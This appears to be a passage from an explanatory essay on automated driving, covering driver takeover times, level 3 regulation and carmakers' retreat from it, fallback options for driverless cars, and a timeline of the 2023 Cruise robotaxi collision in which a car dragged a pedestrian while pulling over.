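Regaining awareness of the traffic takes longer than reaching for the wheel. In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after taking back control, which took 35 to 40 seconds in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues.

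These experiments took place in simulators and laboratories, where crashes are harmless and participants expect something to happen. The exact times could differ on a real road, but drivers would probably still touch the controls before they understood the traffic.

Regulation No. 157 deals with only part of that gap. When a driver grips the wheel during a request, the car must check that they are attentive before it hands over control. A driver who is looking mainly at the road ahead passes this check. By Lu's figures, a driver could pass several seconds before knowing where the other cars are, and longer before judging their speeds well. The car also must not switch automatically to a simpler system that keeps steering or controlling speed, although it may phase out small steering corrections and must keep its emergency braking.

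### Level 3 cars and the rules at the end of 2026

Carmakers have been dropping the best-known level 3 systems from new cars. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is removing its system from the updated 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its new S-Class. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that, in the United States, the system had worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada. Drivers paid $2,500 a year to use it, in addition to paying for the hardware.

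Mercedes now says it came to "regret" rushing into level 3, Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. The company replaced its level 3 system with a level 2 one that works in many more places. *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that it plans to go straight from level 2 to level 4 some time after 2030.

Legal responsibility helps explain the retreat. The manufacturer is liable while a level 3 system is driving, so it has a strong reason to set cautious limits. Those limits meant that the cars often handed back control and could be used in few places. A level 2 car can attempt more because the driver is meant to catch its mistakes, but it depends on people to keep watching a system that seldom needs correcting.

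Other carmakers in China and North America still plan level 3 cars. S&P Global found that only a few of the 57 parties to Regulation No. 157, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had written it into national law, as such cars require. China is preparing mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

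On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits, and monitor their cars after sale. The cars must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum passed the same rules under two treaties. The first lets a car approved in one member country be sold in the rest without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which does not allow this automatic recognition.

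WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official of the UN working party gave the date as January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Carmakers therefore probably could not use the rules yet at the end of 2026. American federal guidance is voluntary, and NHTSA is taking comments on an update until July 2027.

### Stop, pull over or drive on

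A car with no driver must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* proposes a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition", for one table in the new global rules.

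The car usually has three options, and each can be the wrong one:

| Option | When it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The car no longer knows what is around it | Another vehicle hits it from behind, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | The car can still steer safely, and there is space at the roadside | It hits a cyclist it failed to detect, or moves when it should stay still |
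| Drive on slowly | The car is in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, with a safer place nearby | Its fault gets worse, or faster traffic runs into it |

Suppose a sensor fault means a car can detect obstacles only within 20 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 39 km/h. On a city street, it could reasonably drive to the next parking space. On a motorway, driving that slowly might be more dangerous than stopping on the hard shoulder.

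The right choice therefore depends on the fault, the road and the people nearby. A rover that halts on firm ground can usually stay there until its team has looked at the data, but a car may have to make a second difficult judgement just after its first has failed.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman crossing there against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

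Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate what followed. Koopman's account draws its timings from Exponent's published report:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.8 | She enters its lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h, then runs over her |
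| 1.8 | It comes to a stop, and a twentieth of a second later begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip makes it begin to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The car had stopped after the impact, but then dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

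The car made that manoeuvre because its software had misjudged the situation in several ways. It classified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. It had lost track of the woman, so it did not detect that someone was underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car also miscalculated its location and did not register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

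The fallback failed partly because it relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the woman. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's. A much simpler check on wheel slip finally stopped the car. Like Perseverance's slip limit, it could detect that the vehicle wasn't moving as commanded without identifying the cause. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Because the check works only once the car is moving, it could limit the harm but not prevent it.

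Cruise's lawyers stressed that none of this would have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Koopman calls that narrowly true but argues that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the car's lane would have been enough. Koopman also advises caution about the evidence, because Cruise commissioned the reports and parts of Exponent's are heavily redacted.

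In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars because after some collisions a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects, and not move until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. The Cruise car moved because it had no evidence of a person under it, but Koopman would require evidence that nobody was there before the car moved.

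The ask-or-act rule supports him. Dragging someone is so much worse than blocking a lane for another minute that even a very small chance of a person underneath justifies waiting. The wait would also have been short, because remote workers connected within 5 seconds of the impact, while the car was already pulling over, and they had seen the woman on its bonnet.

Koopman suggests that criticism of its earlier cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design the car to move so quickly. The 2025 San Francisco outage put similar pressure on Waymo. A rule that cars must clear the lane promptly therefore needs an exception for collisions.

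Staying still helps an injured person only if somebody then calls for help. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services that night. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact. The emergency crews used the car's connection to ask the remote workers to keep it still while the crews freed the woman.
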